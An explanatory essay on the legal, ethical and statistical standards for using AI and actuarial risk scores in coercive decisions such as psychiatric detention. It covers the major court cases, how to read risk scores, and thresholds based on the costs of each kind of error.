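# Standards for AI in decisions that override a person's autonomy

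## Overriding a person's autonomy, and the ways AI takes part

Hospitals, courts and public agencies sometimes detain, restrain, treat or supervise people against their will. Such an act, which restricts a person's liberty or control over their body, is called a coercive intervention. Statistical tools have informed these decisions for decades, mostly by estimating how likely someone is to become violent, commit another crime or miss a court date. Researchers are now building machine-learning systems for the same purposes. The debate over standards is about what a tool's makers and users must show before anyone may use its output against a person, and what that person can do in response.

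In a hypothetical case, a woman who admitted herself to a psychiatric ward two weeks ago wants to go home, but her doctor finds a high risk score in her record. *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning* (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model that produces such a score. It uses Danish hospital records to estimate, on the last day of a voluntary stay, the chance that the patient will be readmitted involuntarily within 180 days. The data covered 50,634 discharges, of which 1,672 were followed by an involuntary admission in that window.

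The researchers intended the algorithm to help with prevention. In Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*, team member Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggests close outpatient follow-up for high-risk patients and stresses that the algorithm cannot replace clinical assessment. The score could lead to a home visit for the woman, but her doctor would receive it on the day she asks to leave, and it could persuade a cautious doctor to keep her in hospital.

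### Autonomy and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the simplest definition of autonomy as governing oneself, which means acting on desires and considerations that are one's own and not simply imposed from outside. Philosophers usually add competency conditions, which cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from debilitating illness, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires really belong to the person. On many accounts, a desire belongs to a person if she would endorse it on reflection. A person can also lack autonomy in only one area. The entry's example is an addicted smoker who runs his own life in general but cannot control his smoking.

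Freedom is something else, the ability to act without constraint. A locked ward door takes away the woman's freedom whatever state she is in. Whether it also overrides her autonomy depends on whether her wish to go home is competent and her own, and the people holding the key may well believe that it comes from her illness. (The law has its own test here, capacity, meaning the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time.)

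Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Few people think coercion is always wrong, and it is usually justified either as protection of others or as paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, John Stuart Mill accepted only the first justification, holding that a person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him but not to compel him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will do them good. Its examples include civil commitment (detention in a psychiatric hospital under civil rather than criminal law) when the danger is to the patient herself.

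Paternalists disagree about when it is justified to override a person's choice for that person's own good. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross.

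A risk score matters more to some of these arguments than to others. If the doctor fears that the woman will attack her brother, the probability of an attack is one of the main considerations. If the doctor fears for the woman herself, a soft paternalist first needs to know whether she understands the danger and chooses to leave anyway, which a probability of future harm cannot show. The Danish score fits neither argument well, because it predicts involuntary admission, which other people decide on, and does not distinguish danger to herself from danger to others.

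### Pressure that is voluntary on paper

Much of the pressure put on patients involves no court or paperwork. *Voluntary in quotation marks* (Potthoff, Gather and colleagues, 2022) contrasts formal coercion (involuntary admission, forced treatment, seclusion, restraint), which most countries regulate by law, with informal pressure, which the law typically does not regulate. It describes a scale of pressure, only the upper end of which amounts to coercion. The scale runs from persuasion by argument, through emotional leverage within a relationship and offers that leave the patient better off, to threats that leave her worse off if she refuses.

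An offer of voluntary psychiatric admission can be close to a threat. For *Exploring Patients’ Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission*, Silva, Bachelard and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve patients in Switzerland. One said that "administratively, it was voluntary", but that the junior doctor had promised to section her (detain her under mental health law) if she did not agree to go in. Her experience does not seem unusual. A 2012 review cited in the study found that around a quarter of voluntary inpatients felt coerced, while around a quarter of legally detained patients did not. Voluntary patients can also find it hard to leave. The suicidal women interviewed for *… I felt completely stranded* had all come in voluntarily, but some could not leave the hospital when they wanted to.

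Smart, Kalathil and colleagues (2025), in *“Involuntary” and “Voluntary” in Psychiatric, Behavioral, and Mental Health Services*, collected 203 definitions from American clinical literature and found no consensus on what the two terms mean. Some writers use "involuntary voluntary" for a patient who agrees to admission under pressure. People who want to be admitted may also have to go through commitment, because some hospitals accept only committed patients.

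This affects any tool built on hospital records. A patient who stays because a doctor threatened her with detention enters the database as voluntary, so a model that predicts involuntary admissions will be trained on her record as a case where none occurred. A doctor can also use a score to pressure a patient, by telling her that the computer rates her as high risk and that it would be easier for everyone if she agreed to stay. If she agrees, there is no formal decision that she could appeal.

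### Where it happens

Civil commitment is the setting closest to the woman's case. According to *Open doors by fair means*, a German clinic can hold someone for roughly 24 to 48 hours, depending on the state, without a judge's authorization. A hospital that may lawfully detain a patient may still lack the power to medicate her by force. In restraint, staff hold a patient down, strap her to a bed or sedate her to control her behaviour. Pretrial detention jails an accused person before any conviction, usually for fear that they will flee or offend again. Parole boards decide whether a prisoner gets out early and under what supervision. In child removal, an agency takes a child from its parents against their wishes and sometimes against the child's. In an emergency welfare check, police or medical staff come to someone's door uninvited, often because of a suicide warning, and may take the person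 to hospital.

### A ladder of AI involvement

An AI system can have very different amounts of formal power in any of these decisions. The six levels below run from weakest to strongest. The examples use the woman on the ward unless a real tool illustrates the level better.

1. The system raises an alert, and a clinician takes a look. The Dutch model in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care using clinical notes* is a candidate for this role. It identified just over half of compulsory-care cases 60 days ahead, and about nine in ten of its flags were correct.
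2. It drafts a report. A language model summarizes the woman's file for a hearing, and a psychiatrist edits the summary and signs it.
3. It gives a score. Two American tools, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), do this for criminal defendants.
4. It recommends an action, such as "delay discharge" or, in court, "release with supervision". The doctor or judge may disregard the advice.
5. It sets a default. Hospital policy keeps in everyone above a certain score unless the doctor writes down a reason to let them go.
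6. It binds the decision. The discharge software will not issue the woman's papers while her score is above the limit, and nobody on the ward can change that.

The examples on the top two rungs are hypothetical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, notes that a human still makes the final decision in pretrial, sentencing and parole cases. The ladder also ranks only formal power, which can differ from actual influence. Judges often depart from algorithmic recommendations, so a tool on the fourth rung may change little. A drafted report is only on the second rung, yet it may contain most of what a judge learns about the patient.

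### Four kinds of tool

An actuarial tool combines fixed factors by a fixed rule into a risk score. The PSA has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated a weight for each with logistic regression, then rounded the weights to whole numbers so that staff could add up the points. Equivant, the company that supplies COMPAS, publishes little about how the tool works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar additive structure.

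In structured professional judgment, a clinician rates a list of factors and then forms an overall view of the risk. The HCR-20, a twenty-item guide to assessing violence risk, is a well-known example. The list makes sure the clinician considers each item, but no formula turns the ratings into a conclusion.

In machine learning, an algorithm learns from past cases how to combine the predictors. The resulting model may be fairly easy to follow, like a single decision tree, or it may be a "black box", like a neural network, in which even specialists find it hard to trace how inputs lead to an output. The Danish model used 1,828 predictors, including diagnoses, drugs, blood tests and earlier restraint. Of these, 1,134 came from the free text of clinical notes, as counts of words and word pairs and as numerical summaries of meaning.

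Language models can read case files or write them. Five of the 38 studies reviewed in *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) used language processing to make predictions from police reports or medical records. *Applications of artificial intelligence in forensic mental health* (Parmigiani, Meynen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "discriminative" AI, which has been used to predict aggression and reoffending, from "generative" AI, and lists fabricated facts among the dangers of generative AI. A scoring tool can put the woman's risk too high or too low, while a drafting tool can state that she threatened her brother when she never did, an error a reader can only discover by checking the file.

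Most deployed criminal-justice risk tools are still the older additive kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in actual use and could identify only one instance, a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. One likely reason is that the gains are small. Machine learning does best with rich data such as images or text, while a criminal risk tool typically uses a handful of facts about age, record and employment. Even with the much richer Danish records, the more complex model did only slightly better, with an AUC (a measure explained below) of 0.84 against 0.83 for a form of logistic regression.

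### How to read a risk score

A table can show the basic statistics for a hypothetical tool that gives each of 100 patients leaving a ward one of three risk scores. Each score is the predicted probability of a harmful event in the next six months.

| Risk score | Patients | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 |

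The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the event, here 10%. The risk threshold is the score at or above which the hospital intervenes. With a threshold of 40%, the tool flags ten patients. Four of them have the event, so the positive predictive value is 40%. The other six are false positives, people flagged as high risk who would not have had the event. The tool also misses six patients who have the event, and these are false negatives.

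If the hospital lowers the threshold to 10%, the false negatives fall from six to three, but the false positives rise from six to 33. The better threshold depends on how bad it is to hold a harmless person compared with releasing someone who comes to harm, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of a tool when the event it predicts is rare. At the 40% threshold the tool is right about 88 patients out of 100, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 90.

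AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. The tool in the table has an AUC of about 0.72.

A model with a respectable AUC can still produce many false positives. Aarhus University reports that about 36 of every 100 patients the Danish model marks as high risk have an involuntary admission within six months, so about 64 do not. That is still a strong signal, since the rate is roughly eleven times the base rate of 3.3%. A low-risk label adds little information, because about 97 of every 100 patients who receive it avoid involuntary admission, about the same proportion as among all patients.

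Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The tool in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the patients with a score of 40% have the event, and the same holds in the other two rows. If every score were doubled, to 80%, 20% and 10%, each patient's predicted risk would be twice her actual risk, and a hospital with a threshold of 20% would flag 40 people instead of ten. The AUC would be unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, so it can't be used to detect this error. Of the 38 studies that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed, 29 reported an AUC, with values from 0.68 to 0.99, but only eight reported anything about calibration.

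## The legal grounds for coercion and the standard of proof

Whether a doctor may detain a patient in hospital depends on which grounds for detention the law accepts and how strong the hospital's proof must be. Even a perfectly calibrated score cannot settle that question. Most of the leading cases date from the 1970s, long before anyone applied machine learning to hospital records, but a prediction from software has to fit the same legal grounds as one from a psychiatrist.

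### Mental illness and danger

In the nineteenth century, an American family could send a relative to an asylum indefinitely if a physician certified the admission. A need for treatment was sufficient grounds. SAMHSA's *Civil Commitment and the Mental Health Care Continuum* (2019), a report for the US government's mental health agency, traces how courts and legislatures came to require that the person also be dangerous.

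The best-known case is O'Connor v. Donaldson (1975). Florida had kept Kenneth Donaldson in a state hospital for almost fifteen years because he had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and supposedly needed care. According to Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*, he was not dangerous, the hospital gave him no meaningful treatment, and friends had offered to help him live outside. The Supreme Court ruled that a state may not confine, "without more", a non-dangerous person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. Lawyers still argue about "without more", which might allow a state to confine a non-dangerous person if the hospital treats him.

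Foucha v. Louisiana (1992) concerned the reverse case, a man who might be dangerous but was not ill. A court had found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Doctors later concluded that he had no mental illness, probably because a drug-induced psychosis had passed, but one of them would not vouch for his behaviour if he were released. Louisiana wanted to keep him until he proved he was safe. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the state could not go on confining him in a psychiatric hospital solely because he might be dangerous.

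Five years later the Court let states use a much broader definition of illness. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children over several decades and was nearing the end of a prison sentence when Kansas applied to commit him under a new statute for "sexually violent predators". The statute covered people with a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made further sexual violence likely, even if they had no recognised mental illness. Hendricks admitted that he could not control his urges under stress, and in Kansas v. Hendricks (1997) the Court upheld his commitment, again by five to four. The state still had to prove more than danger, but a condition that made it hard for him to control himself was enough.

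Under American constitutional law, a high risk score cannot justify detention on its own. The score is evidence of danger, but the state must separately prove that the person has a disorder. A diagnosis used to calculate the score does not count as that proof. The Danish model, for example, uses diagnoses as recorded, whether or not they are correct.

Europe has a similar rule in the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits the detention of "persons of unsound mind". In Winterwerp v. the Netherlands (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for such detention: objective medical expertise must establish a true mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and the detention may last only as long as the disorder does. Frits Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but he won because the Dutch courts had never given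 him a hearing.

Some risk tools are poorly suited to the requirement that the disorder persist. In *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*, Gooding and Maker (2024) discuss legal scholar Bernadette McSherry's criticism that some instruments rely entirely on "static" factors, such as the age at which a person first offended, which treatment cannot change. A patient could recover completely without her score changing, so the score is poor evidence that she still needs to be in hospital.

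Another question is whether something short of detention would be enough. In Lake v. Cameron (1966), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that when the danger is only to the patient, the loss of liberty should not go "beyond what is necessary for their protection". Lawyers call this the principle of the least restrictive alternative. To apply it, a judge has to compare the woman's prospects in hospital with her prospects at home with, say, a daily visit from a nurse. The Danish score estimates what usually happens to patients after discharge under whatever care they received, so it does not provide that comparison.

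### How sure the court must be

American law has three main standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute about money, the claimant must show that their version is more likely than not to be true, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence" falls between the two. The choice of standard allocates the risk of error between the two sides, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in Addington v. Texas (1979).

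Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him for threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill and did not dispute the state's account of his threats and assaults. He disputed only the psychiatrists' conclusion that he was probably dangerous. A jury found against him on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". Addington argued that Texas should have to meet the criminal standard, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

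The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both views. A preponderance standard makes the patient share the risk of error equally with the state, although he has far more to lose. But the Court did not think the criminal standard was necessary, since commitment is not punishment, doctors and relatives have later chances to notice a mistake, and a seriously ill person who goes free may suffer for it. It also reasoned that a criminal jury decides whether the accused did a particular thing, whereas commitment depends on how experts interpret the facts. It doubted that a state "could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt" that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous. An earlier federal appeals opinion, *United States v. J Brown*, had reasoned similarly that dangerousness is a propensity rather than an event, and had suggested an intermediate standard.

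This last argument is hard to reconcile with the Court's footnotes, which list about a dozen jurisdictions that already used the criminal standard for commitment. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. Unreliable evidence is normally a reason to doubt the side that relies on it, so it seems odd to lower the standard of proof because of it. (Four years later, in Barefoot v. Estelle, the Court allowed psychiatrists to make predictions of this sort to juries in death penalty cases.) It is unclear how much the choice of standard changes outcomes. The Court admitted that it had found no study comparing how juries apply all three standards.

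Massachusetts was among those jurisdictions and still requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Kealy and Domzalski (2025), in *Involuntary Commitment*, describe its law from the perspective of lawyers who defend patients. The hospital must prove that the patient has a substantial mental illness, that there is a likelihood of serious harm, and that no less restrictive option would keep the patient or others safe. An initial order can last six months. But they report that courts often commit people because of their illness without the required link to harm, which suggests that setting a demanding standard does not ensure that courts apply it.

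This standard of proof also does not apply on the first day. Massachusetts doctors can detain someone for evaluation if they have "reason to believe" that the person would otherwise be likely to suffer or cause serious harm, and Kealy and Domzalski note that a preliminary diagnosis or an unverified report from a third party can be enough. A person who enters a facility on the Friday before a holiday weekend may wait nearly two weeks to see a judge. A risk score is likely to have the most influence in those early days, when the hospital has little other information and no court is reviewing the detention.

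Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a disability benefits case cited in Addington, concerns how much checking the state owes a person. George Eldridge had lost his benefits without a prior hearing, and the Supreme Court held that he had not been entitled to one. Under the Court's test, judges weigh the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. They also consider the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake and how far an additional safeguard would reduce that risk.

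A tool's error rates bear directly on this middle factor. Suppose a hospital gives the judge the woman's score but won't give her lawyer the records behind it. One of those records might describe an assault by another patient with a similar name. Handing over the records would be almost no burden, the mistake could deprive her of liberty for months, and only her lawyer is likely to catch it. The Mathews test seems to favour disclosure here, but judges do not always agree. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a COMPAS score although the company kept its method secret.

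### How great the danger must be

A judge applying the clear and convincing standard also needs to know how probable harm must be for a patient to meet the legal test. *A Definite Maybe* (1978), by the psychologist John Monahan and the law professor David Wexler, distinguishes this question from how sure the judge must be that the patient meets the test. Courts had treated the two questions as one.

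Suppose a hospital has followed 2,000 earlier patients with the woman's score, and 400 of them seriously harmed someone. Leaving aside whether their record is evidence about her, a judge can be very sure that the risk for patients with that score is close to 20%, because the margin of error for a group that large is only about two percentage points. The proof of that figure is clear and convincing, and might even satisfy the criminal standard. But if the statute requires harm to be more likely than not, the figure is strong evidence against the hospital's case, because it shows that about four in five such patients will not seriously harm anyone.

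The opposite can also happen, when the estimated risk is high but uncertain. Suppose another hospital has followed only 20 patients with a certain score, and 12 of them harmed someone. The estimated risk is 60%, which would make harm likely. But with so few patients, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to about 80%, so a judge could not be confident that it was above half.

The Supreme Court's worry about the criminal standard depends on what has to be proved. Nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a patient will be violent, but it is sometimes possible to prove to that standard that her risk exceeds a stated level, provided that the legislature has stated one. Legislatures generally describe the risk in words rather than numbers. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, a study of risk perception in mental health law, notes that most American states copied California's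 word "dangerous", while others refer to a "likelihood" of serious harm. Massachusetts uses "substantial" and "very substantial" risk. A judge with no number in mind may end up relying on a vendor's cut-off between "medium" and "high" risk.

Massachusetts also requires the harm to be imminent, which the state's highest court takes to mean within days or weeks rather than months. The Danish model predicts risk over 180 days. If the 36% risk among the patients it flags were spread evenly over that period, it would come to less than 2% a week.

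### A threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory offers a way to choose the number. Let p be the probability that the patient will do serious harm if the hospital releases her. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive (a wrongful detention) and C_fn the cost of a false negative (a missed harm). Correct decisions have zero cost in this simple version.

If the hospital detains her, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has made a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it lets her go, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Detention has the lower expected cost when

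(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

and rearranging this gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Relative cost of the errors | Detain if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| A missed harm is four times as bad as a wrongful detention | 20% |
| They are equally bad | 50% |
| A wrongful detention is three times as bad as a missed harm | 75% |
| A wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a missed harm | 91% |

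In the hypothetical ward of 100 patients, ten have a 40% risk of harm, thirty a 10% risk and sixty a 5% risk. If a wrongful detention counts as one unit and a missed harm as four, the hospital should hold the first ten. Holding them would mean six wrongful detentions (six units), while releasing them would lead to four harms (sixteen units). The hospital should release the thirty, because holding them would mean 27 wrongful detentions (27 units) to prevent three harms (twelve units). If a wrongful detention is instead ten times as bad as a missed harm, the hospital should not hold anyone on the ward.

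The same formula applies to the standard of proof, with p as the chance that the patient meets the legal test. The Supreme Court gave no figures in Addington, but it called the possible injury to the individual "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state", which implies a threshold above 50%. It also denied that it is "much better" for an ill person to go free than for a healthy one to be committed, which is hard to reconcile with treating a wrongful commitment as ten times as bad as a wrongful release.

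One weakness of the simple version is that it assumes detention always works and places no burden on patients who really would have done harm. If detention instead places a burden of one unit on everyone held, and always prevents a harm of four units, it is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1, where p is the risk of harm. The threshold is therefore 25%. If home visits would prevent half of the harms while barely restricting anyone's liberty, the added benefit of detention is preventing the other half. Detention is then worthwhile when 2p is greater than 1, and the threshold rises to 50%. The principle of the least restrictive alternative has a similar effect. Massachusetts courts require the alternative only to bring the risk below the statutory threshold, not to remove it entirely.

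Many people object to weighing the harms against each other at all. When the danger is to the woman's brother, she loses her liberty for his safety, and it isn't obvious that his gain can cancel her loss. A wrong that the state commits also differs from a harm that it fails to prevent. The law professor Jerry Mashaw made a related complaint about the Mathews test in 1976, arguing that its cost-benefit approach left out dignity and equality.

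Even someone who accepts the single scale has trouble assigning numbers to the two errors, because they are not equally visible. If a discharged patient kills someone, newspapers report it and the hospital holds an inquiry. A patient detained needlessly looks just like one detained rightly, since neither hurts anyone. The hospital will probably learn to fear releasing a dangerous patient more than detaining someone needlessly. It may also underestimate the harm of needless detention, which can last long after discharge. Kealy and Domzalski describe patients who distrust medical providers after forced treatment, which affects whether they accept care later.

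These are good reasons not to treat the formula's output as the right answer, but weaker reasons not to use it at all, because any fixed cut-off implies a ratio between the two harms. A hospital that detains everyone with a risk above 10% treats a missed harm as nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if no one there chose that ratio. Calculating the ratio from the cut-off at least gives a patient's lawyer something specific to dispute.

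### The case against psychiatric detention

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a threshold at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and Article 14 adds that the existence of a disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". In its 2015 guidelines, the committee that monitors the treaty interprets Article 14 as prohibiting detention based on an actual or perceived impairment, even in combination with danger to the person or to others. States negotiating the treaty had discussed limiting the ban to detention based "solely" on disability but decided against it.

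The argument is mainly about equality. Suppose two men each have a 20% chance of seriously injuring someone in the next year. One has schizophrenia, and the other drinks heavily and has a history of bar fights. In most countries the state can lock up the first man in advance but has to wait for the second to commit an offence. The threshold formula cannot explain this difference, because it has no term for diagnosis. The argument also counts against Foucha, because by requiring a mental disorder as well as danger, the Court protected everyone from preventive detention except people with a disorder. The committee holds that the criminal law and other general laws should apply to disabled people who endanger others as they apply to everyone else, and that people in crisis should get support in making decisions instead of having someone else decide for them.

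Prediction tools can make the unequal treatment worse, because somebody has to choose whom to monitor. Gooding and Maker describe SAFEHOME, a proposal put to the Trump administration in 2019 to study whether phones and smartwatches could detect when mentally ill people were about to turn violent. The government did not adopt it. Even a very accurate version would have monitored people because of a diagnosis while leaving the bar fighter unmonitored.

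Psychiatric bodies reply that abolition would hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Protection of human rights during involuntary treatment in mental healthcare services* (Rojnic Kuzman, Fiorillo and Beezhold, 2025) sets out the European Psychiatric Association's position that coercion should be a last resort and regularly reviewed, but that ending it without well-funded alternatives would harm patients and others. Its examples of cases where coercion may be ethical include acute delirium with aggression and severe psychosis in a patient who refuses care. The *BCMHA Charter Challenge opening statement* (2025) from BCSS, a Canadian schizophrenia society, goes further and argues that involuntary care "saves lives and enhances liberty" despite its short-term effect on autonomy. UN bodies also disagree with each other, as the Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, accepts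 detention that is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm.

The psychiatrists seem to have the stronger argument about consequences, at least for now. No country has tried complete abolition with the alternatives in place, and a person in acute delirium cannot wait until one does. Their argument on equality is weaker. If detention is justified because illness has taken away someone's ability to decide, the same reason applies to anyone who cannot decide, whatever the cause, but not to everyone with a diagnosis and a high enough score. Rojnic Kuzman and colleagues come close to this view in noting that general hospitals regularly treat confused patients by force and in calling for the same standards there. (The disability committee would still object, because it also rejects tests of mental capacity.) Rojnic Kuzman and colleagues also cite evidence that measures such as staff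 training and debriefing after incidents have reduced coercion on wards by 20 to 60%. Since reductions that large are possible, much of the coercion now in use can hardly be a last resort.

### Which way the law is moving

England and Wales have made detention somewhat harder. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, a hospital could detain a patient for treatment if this was necessary for her health or safety or to protect other people. The Mental Health Act 2025 allows this only if serious harm may otherwise result, and requires doctors to consider the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm and how soon it would occur. The new test is much more specific about how great the danger must be, although it sets no percentage. The tribunals that review detention still decide on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. The government expects it to take up to ten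 years to bring the whole Act into force.

The United States, by contrast, is moving toward broader criteria for civil commitment. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Kealy and Domzalski, urges states to expand their commitment laws and endorses long-term institutional care for homeless people with mental illness. The order cannot change state statutes or overrule O'Connor, but several states were already loosening their criteria. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) reviews these changes. New York clarified in 2025 that a substantial risk of harm can include being unable to meet one's basic needs for food, shelter or medical care. California added severe substance use disorders to its criteria in 2023, three years after its state auditor found no evidence for widening them and blamed a shortage of treatment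 places.

Broader grounds change what a tool would have to predict, because an instrument for assessing violence is little use for deciding whether someone can feed herself. Practice also varies so much between states that a model trained in one may learn patterns that do not hold in another. Data cited in the same review put emergency psychiatric detentions at 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut and 966 in Florida. Since 2022, Minnesota law has required criminal courts to use validated risk assessments when deciding how closely to supervise defendants who are unfit to stand trial.

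Canada's most important recent ruling concerns what a hospital may do after it has detained someone. British Columbia presumed that every involuntary patient was incapable of making decisions about psychiatric treatment and let the facility's director consent for them. The province's Supreme Court struck this system down in a decision released on 30 July 2026, according to Health Justice's *Court finds BC’s involuntary treatment approach violates the Charter*. Mach (2026), in *BC Supreme Court*, reports that Justice Lauren Blake found breaches of the rights to liberty and equality in the Canadian Charter. British Columbia was the only province or territory with no assessment of whether patients could decide for themselves (the capacity test), and Blake held that the presumption reinforced a stereotype about people with mental disorders. *Significant Charter Win for the Council of Canadians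 with Disabilities*, by McCarthy Tétrault, the law firm that brought the case, adds that she found the system arbitrary, overbroad and procedurally unfair. A hospital that inferred incapacity from a risk score, without examining the patient, would be open to much the same criticism.

The case did not challenge detention itself. BCSS's *New reforms must retain involuntary admission and treatment* stresses this and calls for the replacement law to keep both powers. Some families feel strongly about these powers. In a Government of British Columbia release supporting an earlier amendment to the Act, one mother said her daughter "would likely be dead or in prison" without timely treatment. Blake suspended her ruling for six months to give the legislature time to write new rules, so hospitals can keep using the old ones until about the end of January 2027.

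## How well clinicians, judges and statistical tools predict harm

Any law that allows people to be detained as dangerous requires someone to predict who will cause harm. For a long time, psychiatrists usually made these predictions. Their accuracy was hard to judge because patients detained as dangerous had few chances to show that a prediction was wrong. In 1966, a Supreme Court ruling unintentionally created a test of these predictions.

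### Clinicians without tools

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault, and in 1961 the state moved him to a hospital its corrections department ran for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended that December, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In Baxstrom v. Herold, the Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without a jury trial or a proper review of his dangerousness. The state then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them.

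Steadman reports in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that over the next four years, only 26 of the 967 patients went back to a hospital for the criminally insane, and about 20% had any record of assault. In his sample, 121 patients got out into the community, where they spent an average of about two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of them (17%), and courts convicted nine.

The patients were 47 years old on average and had spent about 14 years in these institutions, so Steadman warned against treating them as typical of new admissions. The psychiatrists may have been better at ranking patients by risk than the totals suggest. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of that group had a recorded assault. But the men in that group were about ten years older, and age alone might explain much of the difference. The psychiatrists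 clearly set the threshold for holding patients too low, since they held hundreds of people who turned out to be manageable in an ordinary hospital.

Steadman hoped to identify the dangerous patients but mostly could not. The men who went back had worse criminal histories, averaging 9.2 on a 15-point scale, compared with 6.0 for all the men. But more than 90% of the patients who scored nine or above never went back. When only about 3% of a group has the outcome, predictions based on even a real difference like this one are mostly false positives.

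In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered psychiatrists' predictions of violence in a death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury had to decide, among other things, whether he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists testified that he would, and one of them, James Grigson, said he was "100% sure". Neither psychiatrist had examined Barefoot, so they answered questions about a hypothetical man with his history.

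The American Psychiatric Association filed a brief supporting Barefoot. According to a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court, the association's best estimate was that two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence are wrong. The majority replied that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that cross-examination and opposing experts would help a jury recognise the bad predictions. It compared banning such testimony to trying to "disinvent the wheel", because decisions about bail, sentencing and parole all depend on predictions.

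This trust in opposing experts is hard to reconcile with the trial, where Barefoot's side offered no expert evidence against the two psychiatrists. Texas allowed a poor defendant $500 to cover both investigation and experts. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the Court's "most roundly-criticized" criminal procedure decision in modern history. The majority's one good argument was that excluding the psychiatrists would not get rid of the prediction, because the Court had already allowed jurors to predict danger on their own. Similarly, a judge who refuses to look at a risk score still has to decide how dangerous the woman on the ward is, so the score should be compared with whatever the judge would otherwise rely on.

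"Two out of three wrong" may also be less bad than it sounds. It means a positive predictive value of about one in three, which, as with the Danish model, can't be interpreted without the base rate. If 10% of such patients would become violent, a psychiatrist who is right about a third of the people he flags is doing more than three times as well as chance, but if a third of them would, he is doing no better than chance.

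Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, followed 357 patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department expected to be violent, along with a comparison group matched on age, race, sex and admission status. Over six months, they interviewed the patients and people who knew them well, and checked official records. Of the patients expected to be violent, 53% were, against 36% of the comparison group. The predictions were no better than chance for women.

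If the clinicians' yes-or-no prediction is treated as a score with two values, these figures give an AUC of about 0.59, a poor result. Clinicians would do somewhat better in everyday practice, because the matching removed differences they could normally use, such as younger patients being more often violent. The interviews also found more violence than other methods had, so some predictions that earlier studies counted as wrong may have been right about violence that never reached an official record.

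Shorter-term forecasts seem to be easier. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* (2006) combined a six-item checklist with a clinician's overall impression of the risk to predict physical attacks on acute psychiatric wards in the near future. The combination had an AUC of 0.89 among 300 newly admitted patients. Predicting trouble on the ward tonight is quite different from predicting what a patient will do at home over the next six months, so a doctor's good record at the first is not much evidence of skill at the second.

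### The case for formulas

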